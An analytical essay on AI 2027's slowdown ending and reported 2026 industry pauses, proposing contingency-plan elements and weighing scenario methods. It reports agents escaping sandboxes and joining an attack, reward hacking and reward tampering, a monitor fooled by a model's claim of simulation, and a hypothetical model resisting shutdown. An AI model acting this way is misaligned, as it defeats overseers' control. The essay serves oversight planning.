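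Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it found biased reasoning and recklessness, and admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but a committee that had voted based on the July account would have relied on the wrong explanation. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

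### A pause with exceptions

A company can continue most of its work during a pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work during its August pause. The company moved safety and alignment work into the secure new environments first. This order is sensible because it gives safety researchers a head start, and OpenBrain could have done the same.

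The September pause was broader, but it had an exception that resembles OpenBrain's conduct in AI 2027. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company used its strongest models to test its repairs. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws and ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming.

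Such tests are probably better than any that people could run alone. They would be much less reassuring if Agent-4 ran them, because it could leave an escape route out of its report. OpenAI also found only that there was no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which falls short of a guarantee.

OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, close to the month that respondents in Kokotajlo's show of hands expected a leading company to devote to safety, although neither pause stopped everything. At the fork in October 2027, OpenBrain could also have stopped all research for 11 days and kept most of its lead over DeepCent. The month-by-month estimate of their race puts the loss at about nine of 75 months of unaided research, or an eighth. However, OpenAI used its 11-day pause to find and repair holes in its defences, and identifying a model's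 goals could take much longer.

In the long run, OpenAI's new monitoring may be a greater burden than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which leaves about 17% less for that work if the number of chips is fixed (1 − 1/1.2). Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

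### Going back to an older model

Anthropic made the clearest return to an older model in February, before any of the five decisions. It was training Claude Mythos Preview when it noticed signs of reward hacking, or earning rewards without doing the task properly. The model had begun to address notes to a "reviewer" that nobody had mentioned, and it added many disclaimers to score well on honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version saved before the problem began, and changed the training environments.

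Retreating was easy in this case because the company caught the problem within days, it had a saved version that it trusted, and nobody depended on the model yet. OpenBrain, by contrast, has to go from Agent-4 back to the base of Agent-2. Saving copies often and testing early would make the decision to retreat easier for any company, because it would have less work to lose each time.

OpenAI's plan for GPT-6.1 Astra is similar to how OpenBrain builds Safer-1. The company hopes to keep the base model and repeat the reinforcement learning. That makes sense if the later training caused the trouble, and an experiment at Anthropic suggests that such training can. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did nothing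 as bad. The experiment doesn't show what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is a good reason to examine the later training before discarding the whole model.

Anthropic had already reached a similar view in the spring, when staff were producing training environments faster than they could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its usual work. This may be the best real template for the committee's slowdown, since the company stopped to repair the process that produces its models and decided in advance what would count as finished.

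The closest real case to the shelving of Agent-4 in AI 2027 is OpenAI's response to the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026), but it had never intended to release that model. Anthropic's most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5. On 31 August, outside partners still had access to a version of that model without cyber safeguards, and Anthropic was working on safety practices for those partners.

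### How different were these models from Agent-4?

The models of 2026 seem to have overstepped in order to finish a task, whereas Agent-4 has long-term goals of its own and hides them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no evidence of coordination between agents, goals beyond the assigned task or attempts to evade oversight.

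Better sandboxes are a reasonable response to a reckless model, but they would only delay a scheming one, which could behave well inside the sandbox and wait for a better opportunity. The companies therefore had an easier problem than the committee did, and their quick return to training doesn't show that OpenBrain could have returned to Agent-4 as quickly.

Still, Mythos 5 would be a difficult case for any committee. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but largely carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident because it also accepted the claim that the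 surroundings were simulated.

In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did better, but they might still pass a single test by luck. A model with a 30% failure rate has a 70% chance of passing one such test and about a 3% chance of passing ten independent tests in a row (0.7¹⁰).

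### Promises to pause

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safeguards to the dangers of its models, included such a pledge until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

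That exception would cover much of the committee's debate. Leads are short both in the story and in reality, so a company could nearly always argue that it has no significant lead. Anthropic still paused some of its work in August, despite its weaker promise. It later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But Anthropic hadn't promised these pauses, so nobody can count on similar ones in the future.

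OpenAI has moved towards firmer rules. In August it was rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration.

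Agent-5 has a safety case too, so the details of a safety case matter more than the name. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI's guidelines require someone from another team to write a dissenting report on each safety case. Training pauses automatically if an urgent alarm goes unanswered. The senior reviewers, who include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto.

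A veto would have changed the result of the vote in the race ending, where four of the ten members wanted to stop. Suppose each decision-maker independently has a 40% chance of wanting to stop. A committee of ten that needs six votes to stop would do so 17% of the time, while three reviewers with a veto each would stop 78% of the time. Real reviewers work for the same company and read the same safety case, so they would tend to have doubts about the same runs, and the 78% figure would be lower. They would also stop some safe runs, which is acceptable if the stops are short.

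OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. A board committee oversees the decisions, but the company still writes the rules and judges whether it has met them. InfoCom reports that OpenAI also complains that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage when it didn't know whether other companies had comparable standards, and that it wants shared standards across the industry. Outside evaluators and the White House accord might help check compliance, but neither obliges a company to stop.

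### Would catching an AI in the act be enough?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that even much stronger evidence might not make a company stop. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, he imagined a company that uses AIs for almost all of its intellectual work and catches one trying to escape. Sceptics could dismiss the attempt as one more strange thing a model did, and others could argue that a rival was too close behind for the company to shut the AI down, even though that seems the obvious response.

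So far he looks too pessimistic about the first reaction. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work over behaviour less alarming than a planned escape, even though they had close competitors. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when thezvi judged that Anthropic had a clear edge among the most capable models.

He looks closer to right about what happens next. The companies repaired their defences and carried on with the same kind of model. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and 23 days later another of its agents was on the internet. OpenAI paused again and resumed training in less than two weeks.

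His argument also concerns a company that would lose most of its researchers by stopping, and neither company was in that position. Sam Altman described the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as "normal course" because the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenBrain's leaders have to shut down a model that does a year of research every week and works extremely well for most purposes.

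## Does the slowdown ending amount to a contingency plan?

The slowdown ending does not amount to a contingency plan as it stands, because the characters improvise most of what they do and are lucky. OpenBrain has a committee that can decide to slow down and, from November, a great deal of computing power. But nobody had agreed in advance what evidence would justify stopping Agent-4 or what to do if it refused to stop, and OpenBrain had never practised working without it.

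### What a contingency plan contains

A contingency plan settles in advance what people will do if a particular thing goes wrong. The US military's planning manual, *Joint Planning*, treats contingency plans as "branches and sequels" to campaign plans, which direct the military's everyday operations. A branch is an alternative course that commanders take if something the planners foresaw happens. A sequel is the operation that follows the current one, and planners write different sequels for success and failure.

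According to The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning*, a commercial guide to the doctrine, contingency plans allow for the possibility that the campaign fails. Planners write them before a crisis and expect to adapt them when one comes.

*AI 2027* branches too, but only the reader can see both endings at the fork, while the committee can see neither. The slowdown ending also covers only one outcome of shutting down Agent-4, in which the shutdown works.

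Civil planners use similar ideas to keep computer systems running. The US standards agency NIST publishes the *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010). In a presentation on the guide, NIST relates three quantities. The maximum tolerable downtime is how long an organisation can do without a system. The recovery time objective is how quickly a replacement has to be working, and the recovery point objective is how old the restored data may be.

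The month-by-month estimate of the race with DeepCent gives a rough tolerable downtime for OpenBrain. OpenBrain starts October with a lead equal to 75 months of unaided research. DeepCent does that much in October and November together, so OpenBrain could stop all research for those two months before losing its lead. If OpenBrain instead went back to Agent-3 and worked at its August multiplier of 25, it would still be slightly ahead at the end of December.

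The recovery point is more awkward. After an alarm about an AI, a company wants to return to the newest model it has reason to trust, rather than to its newest backup as it would after a disk failure. The best candidate is Agent-3 as of August, although it is also misaligned. That makes everything Agent-4 did in September suspect, which is 50 of the 75 months. If OpenBrain had to discard all of that work, it would stay ahead only until the end of November, but it could probably recheck some of it instead.

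Military and civil practice together suggest seven elements for a contingency plan: a trigger, someone with the authority to act, a pre-approved action, the means to carry it out, a condition for ending it, rehearsal, and a fallback if the action fails.

### What the White House had planned

Officials in the story do make contingency plans in August 2027, two months before the vote. AI Futures Project describes five pieces of work, most of which concern China.

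| Plan from August 2027 | Event it was meant for | What happens to it in the slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Move rival companies' datacentres to OpenBrain | China threatens America's lead | The President uses it in November |
| Attack Chinese datacentres | The same, as a last resort | Not used |
| Keep a rogue AI from escaping and allying with a foreign adversary | An AI goes rogue | Not used; nobody was sure what such a plan would look like |
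| Emergency shutdown system for datacentres | Anyone detects something suspicious | Not mentioned again |
| Treaty with China on AI | Evidence of a rogue AI, or a threat to nuclear deterrence | Diplomats discuss a pause in December and agree on nothing |

The President uses the plan officials had worked out in most detail, down to the share of the world's computing power OpenBrain would end up with. The rogue-AI plan fits the October crisis much better, but the White House assigned it to a much smaller group because it thought a rogue AI was unlikely.

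The shutdown system had the right trigger, "anything suspicious". The noise test and the probe alarms were certainly suspicious, so under the August agreement OpenBrain should have shut down the datacentres running Agent-4 in September. Either nobody had built the system or nobody thought these signs counted. The trigger was too vague to settle disagreements about what was suspicious.

The debate before the vote also leaves out the most useful plan, the transfer of computing power that later restores America's lead. The opponents of a slowdown mention only sabotage and a treaty as ways to keep that lead. If the committee had expected the transfer to reduce DeepCent's gain from a slowdown to 10 percentage points instead of 30, the threshold for stopping in the earlier calculation would have fallen from 15% to 5%. The members couldn't have been sure of the transfer, because it depended on five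 companies agreeing to it, but they could at least have discussed it.

### The ending, element by element

| Element | What the slowdown ending contains | Is it there? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No agreed threshold; a leaked memo and public anger force the decision | No |
| Decision-maker | The Oversight Committee, which the White House sets up after the leak | Yes, but late |
| Approved action | The transfer of computing power; OpenBrain improvises the memory lock and the investigation | Partly |
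| Resources | Older models, outside researchers whom OpenBrain vets after the vote, and half the world's computing power from November | Mostly |
| Exit condition | None; OpenBrain speeds up again because DeepCent is close | No |
| Rehearsal | None in the story | No |
| Fallback | None if Agent-4 resists or Safer-4 turns out to be misaligned | No |

The missing exit condition does the most harm late in the story. Researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4 but don't get it because, in AI Futures Project's words, DeepCent is "hot on their tails". Nobody has decided what the researchers must show before OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, so the only fixed reference point for the decision is how close DeepCent is.

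Rehearsal would have mattered because OpenBrain no longer knows how to work without its newest models. By June 2027 most of its human staff can't contribute usefully, and the best of them struggle to keep up with AIs that make a week's progress every night. Going back to an older model is much harder for people in that position than for people who had practiced it the month before. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, but the OpenBrain in the story seems to have run none.

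### Five steps in a row

The slowdown ending depends on several things going right in sequence. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five independent steps, each with a 70% chance of working. The chance that all five work is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

A second attempt at each step makes success much more likely. If each attempt works 70% of the time and the two are independent, both fail 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Each step then works 91% of the time, and all five work 62% of the time (0.91⁵).

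The gain is much smaller if both attempts can fail for the same reason. Suppose half of the first attempt's failures have a cause that also makes the backup fail. A step then works 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 80.5% of the time, and all five work 34% of the time.

Agent-4 could defeat several seemingly separate safeguards at once. It runs the company's security, so it might use the same access to find and disable both a memory lock and an emergency shutdown. An older model is a poor backup if Agent-4 guards the server that holds it. OpenBrain also has Agent-4 help train Safer-1, so a single deception could compromise both the old model and its replacement.

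Causes shared by several steps can also help. If competent leadership makes all five steps more likely to work, they will tend to succeed together, and the chance that all five succeed will be higher than 17%. It would reach 70% if they always succeeded or failed as a group. A planner mainly has to avoid having a step and its backup depend on the same thing.

One way to divide the ending into five steps is:

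1. Agent-4 lets OpenBrain lock its memory and shut it down.
2. The researchers catch it lying.
3. Rival companies' computing power restores the lead.
4. The researchers find a training method that produces an aligned model.
5. Alignment survives the handovers to Safer-4.

The second, third and fourth each have some kind of backup. The researchers look for lies in the copies' messages as well as questioning the copies separately. If a company refused to cooperate, the President could try to compel it, although he might lose in court. The team tries many training methods, but it judges them all by reading the model's thoughts and has to finish before the lead runs out.

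The first and last steps have no second chance. If Agent-4 resists, nothing else in the ending would stop it. AI Futures Project writes that the alignment team has "just one shot" with Safer-4. With second chances at three of the five steps, the illustrative total is 0.91³ × 0.7², or 37%. Peace with China until July 2028 would be a sixth step. The President has a fallback of sorts, since he expects to make a deal before a war goes nuclear, but he would be relying on the same diplomacy that failed in December. If that doesn't count as a second chance, the total falls to 26%.

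By these numbers, the next bit of effort is best spent on an independent backup for the shutdown. A good one would raise the 37% to 48%. Making the search for a training method certain to succeed would raise it only to 41%, because that step already has a second chance. Building a shutdown system that Agent-4 can't reach is also much easier than solving alignment.

### The fork as a one-page plan

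OpenBrain and the White House could have written something like this in August 2027. The time limits and other numbers are suggestions.

1. Trigger: If a test on Agent-4 gives more alarms than it does on older models, and nobody can explain why within a day, Agent-4 stops working on its successor and on security. If a different kind of test also gives unexplained alarms, all use of Agent-4 stops.
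2. Who may halt it: Any member of the safety or security team can order a 24-hour halt through a duty officer who has no contact with Agent-4. The head of safety can extend the halt to two weeks. The committee decides after that, and Agent-4 stays off until it does.
3. What takes over: Staff return to the August version of Agent-3, which they keep offline. They also run 25,000 copies of it at all times, so that people stay used to working with it.
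4. Protecting the lead: If the halt lasts more than two weeks, the White House transfers computing power to OpenBrain on terms that the other companies have already accepted. It also tells Beijing what kind of danger OpenBrain has found.
5. Restart: People who haven't relied on Agent-4 must explain every alarm and repeat the tests. The tests must also catch a model that researchers have misaligned on purpose. Seven of the ten committee members must then vote to restart. If OpenBrain can't meet these conditions in 60 days, it retires Agent-4.
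6. If the halt fails: If any copy is still running an hour after the order, staff at the datacentre cut the power with switches that no network can reach. If a copy has escaped, the White House warns other AI companies, allied governments and China. If Agent-3 sets off the same alarms, OpenBrain goes back to Agent-2.
7. Rehearsal: Once a month, without notice, OpenBrain works for a day without Agent-4.

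Under this plan, Agent-4 would have stopped in September, before anyone leaked a memo, because the noise test and the probes are different kinds of test. The committee's 6–4 vote to continue would have left Agent-4 switched off, since restarting it takes seven votes. The plan requires the members who want to continue to win the vote, rather than those who want to stop, as in the story.

Keeping 25,000 copies of Agent-3 ready would take only about 0.6% of OpenBrain's computing power, since in June 2027 the company uses 6% to run 250,000 copies. Going one day a month without Agent-4 would reduce OpenBrain's research by at most about 3%, and by less if Agent-3 filled in.

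The drills also make resistance less attractive. Resisting makes sense for Agent-4 only if it is more likely to work than staying quiet. If only one halt in ten is real, staying quiet works 90% of the time, so resistance would need a better than 90% chance of success. This deterrent works only while a real halt looks like a drill, and Agent-4 could presumably tell the difference once the *New York Times* had reported on it.

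The sixth item is the least reliable. Cutting the power works if all the copies are in datacentres that OpenBrain controls. Once a copy has escaped, a warning may come too late, and the plan has no reliable way to get it back.

### How it compares with a published proposal

Several of these rules come from *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, in which Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse designs safeguards for a government project much like the merged OpenBrain. She would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run. That person might have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams within the hour. If those teams found the concern credible, it would go to a board and a senior official within several more hours. The President could also order a halt. Training could resume only if the technical team presented a safety case and a supermajority of the board accepted it.

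Toyota already lets anyone on a production line pull a cord that stops it. A spy or a disgruntled employee could abuse such a power, and Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker rule that would only let staff request a halt. She thinks this may be too slow if an AI can get out of control within hours, and that requiring senior approval to extend a halt beyond the first hour would limit the damage from a false one. That seems right for OpenBrain, where losing an hour of research matters far less than keeping the model loyal.

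Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal improves on the one-page plan by having a board of technical experts judge only whether a model is safe, while a separate office tracks China's progress. In *AI 2027*, the same ten people weigh both questions in one vote, and researchers and executives who want to continue tell them that DeepCent is two months behind. That estimate turns out to be right, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress for some of the project's recklessness. She concedes that safety and strategy can't be separated completely, and somebody still has to decide how much risk a rival's progress justifies.

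She also takes rehearsal more seriously than anyone at OpenBrain. She models emergency reports on a US system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs exercises that aim to deliver such messages in under ten minutes.

Her emergency procedure is less suited to the fork in one respect, because it mainly concerns training runs, which are technically simple to stop. But Agent-4 is already doing OpenBrain's research and guarding its computers, so the company needs a replacement ready before it can stop using Agent-4. She also wants detailed plans for five crises, including a stolen model and an attempted coup, but none of the five is an AI that keeps running after the order to halt.

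### When the halt outlasts the lead

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She concludes that pauses will likely be necessary and that following her rules would delay AI with general human-level abilities until the science improves. The exit condition is a good one, but if OpenBrain's researchers need a year to meet it and the company's lead lasts two or three months, the committee will come under pressure to lower the standard.

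A longer halt therefore needs an agreement with China. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the government tell China it has paused, share verifiable evidence of the danger, and start work on a treaty. In the slowdown ending, the diplomats begin serious talks only in December, after the lead has gone.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that the two countries don't need futuristic technology, because they could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Auditors inside known companies might miss a secret datacentre, but this matters less if the pause is short. AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden cluster with 5% of a country's computing power would do research about 5% as fast. In a three-month pause, the cheating side would gain four or five days of its normal progress, but over several years the advantage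 could become large.

China's refusal to open DeepCent-2 to the Americans suggests that getting auditors in would still be difficult. Both governments would find it easier to agree on access before either had a model it wanted to hide.

Some of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown want that preparation to start. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading companies asked Washington in July 2026 to help build a slowdown plan. According to Choussat and Khoja, the employees wanted the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the message. That effort would supply some of the resources for a plan, but the plan would still lack a trigger and a person to act on it.

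### "It was never a plan"

*AI 2027* does not offer the slowdown ending as a plan, so failing a test for contingency plans doesn't make the ending a worse forecast. The failure may even make it a better one, since officials who have hardly thought about a rogue AI would probably improvise.

The reply defends the authors but not anyone who is relying on a similar course of events. One of their aims was to draw criticism from people more optimistic than themselves, and AI Futures Project asks the AI companies to describe the future they are aiming for, perhaps in a ten-page scenario. It says Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, but it suggests in a footnote that most of the companies are arguably aiming for something closer to the race ending because they believe their AIs won't be misaligned. Most of the people the group had talked to at leading AI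 companies didn't expect to need a slowdown.

That evidence comes from private conversations before April 2025, and the pauses of 2026 suggest that some of those people have changed their minds. But a company that expects never to slow down has little reason to keep an older model ready or to practise working without its best one. If it is wrong, it will be in the same position as OpenBrain in the scenario's October 2027. A company could show that it expects to slow down by publishing what would trigger a slowdown, naming the people who can order a halt, and reporting how long its last drill took.

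## Does writing branching scenarios improve planning?

Writing a plan as a story is a good way to find flaws in it, but a poor way to judge how likely it is to work. A story with two endings also leaves out most of the futures the plan might face. The AI Futures Project concedes much of this but still thinks anyone with a serious proposal for AI policy should write it out as a story.

### The case for writing it down

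In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by AI Futures Project in October 2025, Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo argue for testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that each actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If nobody can write such a story, something is probably wrong with the policy.

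One of their examples, which starts just before the fork, supposes that Congress passed a law in 2026 making AI developers strictly liable for harm their models cause. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain still has to choose between the risk of losing control of Agent-4 and the risk of losing the race. The law may have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter a company from risking a harm that would also remove the courts. It is therefore hard to write a next paragraph in which the law resolves this dilemma.

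Turner and Kokotajlo accept that liability might still be worth having. Its supporters may worry more about criminals misusing AI, in which case courts would still be there to enforce the law, or they may see liability as one small part of a larger package. Those supporters should then write a story in which the law does matter, and ask how much they had to change their usual expectations of the future to write it.

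The test also changed the group's own plans. In a draft of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder. The writers then realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and moved the technology up their own list of priorities.

Readers have helped find gaps in *AI 2027*. Wei Dai's question about why Agent-4 lets OpenBrain lock its memory was possible only because the story describes who does what, and when. Another gap is the emergency shutdown system that officials agree on in August 2027 and then never use, which is easy to see in a story but would be much easier to miss in a recommendation to "prepare emergency measures". That gap is still there after many rewrites, so writing a scenario doesn't guarantee that its writers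 will notice what is missing.

Passing the test should count for much less than failing it. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and people can write a plausible story for 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. A proposal that passes then has a 60% chance of being good, and one that fails has a 20% chance. A talented writer could probably write plausible stories for even more of the bad ones. Turner and Kokotajlo compare the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which the client is right to demand but shouldn't treat as enough reason to award the contract.

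A commenter on the essay objected to the equilibrium question because governments often act on ego or whim. A footnote in the essay already partly addresses this by allowing for actors who misjudge their interests, as long as the writer makes the reason explicit. That is sensible for one or two odd decisions, but it doesn't help much with a generally erratic government, because nobody can explain its whims in advance.

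### What research on scenarios has found

The best-known success is at the oil company Shell. Pierre Wack, who led its scenario work, described it in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). Before the 1973 crisis, his team had presented managers with scenarios that included a sharp rise in the price of oil, which then happened. Wack thought that simply listing uncertainties did little to help managers, and that a scenario had to change how they understood their business. His account is persuasive about how scenarios get people's attention, but it is limited evidence that they improve decisions, because it covers one company, has no comparison group and comes from the person who ran the programme.

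In an experiment described in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in different words. That would be useful at the fork, where the committee hears one choice described as giving up America's lead but could as easily hear it described as a two-week test. However, the experiment measured people's answers to a decision problem, so it doesn't show that a real organisation would do better in a crisis.

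The evidence against scenarios mostly concerns how people judge probability. A detailed story can never be more likely than a less detailed version of the same story, but it often seems more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion and the break together.

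Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In John Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election thought his victory more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning did.

Considering more scenarios doesn't necessarily help, even for experts. Philip Tetlock reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that when experts worked through detailed possible futures for a country, they raised their estimates for so many of them that the probabilities added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among experts who drew on many different ideas, because they could imagine how almost anything might happen. These experts were otherwise the better forecasters.

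These results are compatible with Wack's. Shell's managers needed to take an oil shock seriously enough to prepare for it, and overestimating its probability would have done them little harm if preparing was cheap. The same is true of keeping an old model ready in case the new one has to be withdrawn. Overestimating can do more harm when a decision depends on the probability itself, such as whether to stop Agent-4 when stopping might hand China the race. A committee that had just read the race ending might well overestimate p, the chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, while one that had just read a thriller about a Chinese victory might overestimate the harm stopping would do.

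Turner and Kokotajlo acknowledge this bias in a footnote. They also list illusory confidence and fixating on one scenario among the drawbacks of their method, and suggest outside reviewers and more scenarios as remedies. Outside reviewers should help find gaps in a story, but it is less clear that they would help with the probabilities, because reading the story could bias them too.

### Two endings, or many futures?

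According to Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020), planners who start from only one scenario are more likely to anchor on it, or stay too close to their first estimate. A second ending should reduce this risk, and was partly meant to. But the two endings of *AI 2027* differ in much more than the vote. In the slowdown ending, the researchers also find a working training method within about a month, while in the race ending nobody finds out whether such a method was available. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the difference between the endings comes from the decision and how much from luck.

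Two missing endings would help to separate the effect of the committee's decision from the effect of the technical facts. In one, the committee slows down but the search for a training method takes a year. This would show how much a slowdown helps when the technical problem is hard. In the other, the committee carries on and Agent-4 turns out to be harmless, which would show what is lost by slowing down over a false alarm.

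Robust decision making, a method from the research organisation RAND, handles this problem by testing each policy in many futures generated by a computer model. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of the futures, rather than the one that does best in the most likely future. They then search for the futures in which that policy fails and try to improve it.

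One way to compare policies is by regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out in a given future than the best available policy would have. The following example uses invented losses for the committee's choice, from 0 (no loss) to 100 (an AI takeover), with regret in brackets.

| Policy | Agent-4 misaligned, fix takes a month | Agent-4 misaligned, fix takes a year | Agent-4 sound | Largest regret |
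|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 (90) | 100 (70) | 0 (0) | 90 |
| Slow down alone | 10 (0) | 60 (30) | 30 (30) | 30 |
| Slow down under an agreement with China | 15 (5) | 30 (0) | 20 (20) | 20 |

The first column shows the future in the slowdown ending, where a unilateral slowdown is the best policy. The agreement is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but it has the lowest worst-case regret across them. A committee that knew only the published story would have no reason to prefer the agreement.

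The method needs a model that can calculate those losses, and nobody has a good one for the fork between the race and slowdown endings. Analysts can simulate how fast a lead shrinks, but not whether five chief executives will agree to a merger or a misaligned AI will betray its government. They also can't test a possibility that nobody has thought of. A detailed story is useful earlier, when planners are still working out what could go wrong.

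Several organisations have taken a middle course by writing a handful of contrasting scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five in *The future of AI*, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. According to Wolf (2025), in *Advanced AI Futures*, they differ in how fast AI progresses and whether a few actors or many control its development. The centre wants policymakers to test their policies against all five. While writing them, it consulted people who wrote other AI scenarios, including *AI 2027*.

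The British government's science office, GO-Science, published a similar set in June 2026. *AI Scenarios 2030* combines six uncertainties into five stories. Even if each uncertainty could go only two ways, there would be 64 combinations, so five stories leave out most of them. The scenarios assume no new action by the British government, so readers can add a policy to each story and see what changes. *AI 2027* is harder to use this way because its plot already includes the government's decisions.

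The essay *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that scenario planning suits AI because neither experts nor forecasting methods can predict AI reliably. Turner and Kokotajlo distinguish scenario planning from their own test, which is for strengthening a single plan. They also say they want to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points. Someone who wanted a contingency plan for the fork would need both methods, because they serve different purposes.

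Other people have begun to write branches. AI Futures Project offered prizes for alternative scenarios, and within weeks a writer called Yitzi had published *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, which is optimistic only for people who would rather not have superhuman AI soon. In it, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests slow the growth of computing power and delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade.

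The group replied that it had left such shocks out because each was individually unlikely. If each of the three had an independent 30% chance, there would be a 66% chance of at least one (1 − 0.7³) but less than a 3% chance of all three. The most probable outcome would be one or two shocks, which is missing both from a story that follows the most likely event at each point, since it would have none, and from Yitzi's, which has all three.

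Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which AI Futures Project published in January 2026, is closer to what a planner needs because it changes some of the assumptions the slowdown ending depends on and follows the consequences. But it changes several at once, so it doesn't show which matters most.

### How the forecast has fared

The AI 2027 team has checked its scenario against events more carefully than most forecasters do. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on what could be measured was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

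The average covers large differences:

- **Coding:** The story had AI solving 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best real score was 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- **Valuation:** The leading company was worth $500 billion in October 2025. In the story, this happened in June.
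- **Length of tasks:** METR measures the length of coding tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. This was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The result also depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged within categories first, so that the seven of 15 predictions about computing power wouldn't dominate, and got 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors' reason is a good one, but the choice of method leaves a good deal of room for judgement when they are grading their own predictions.

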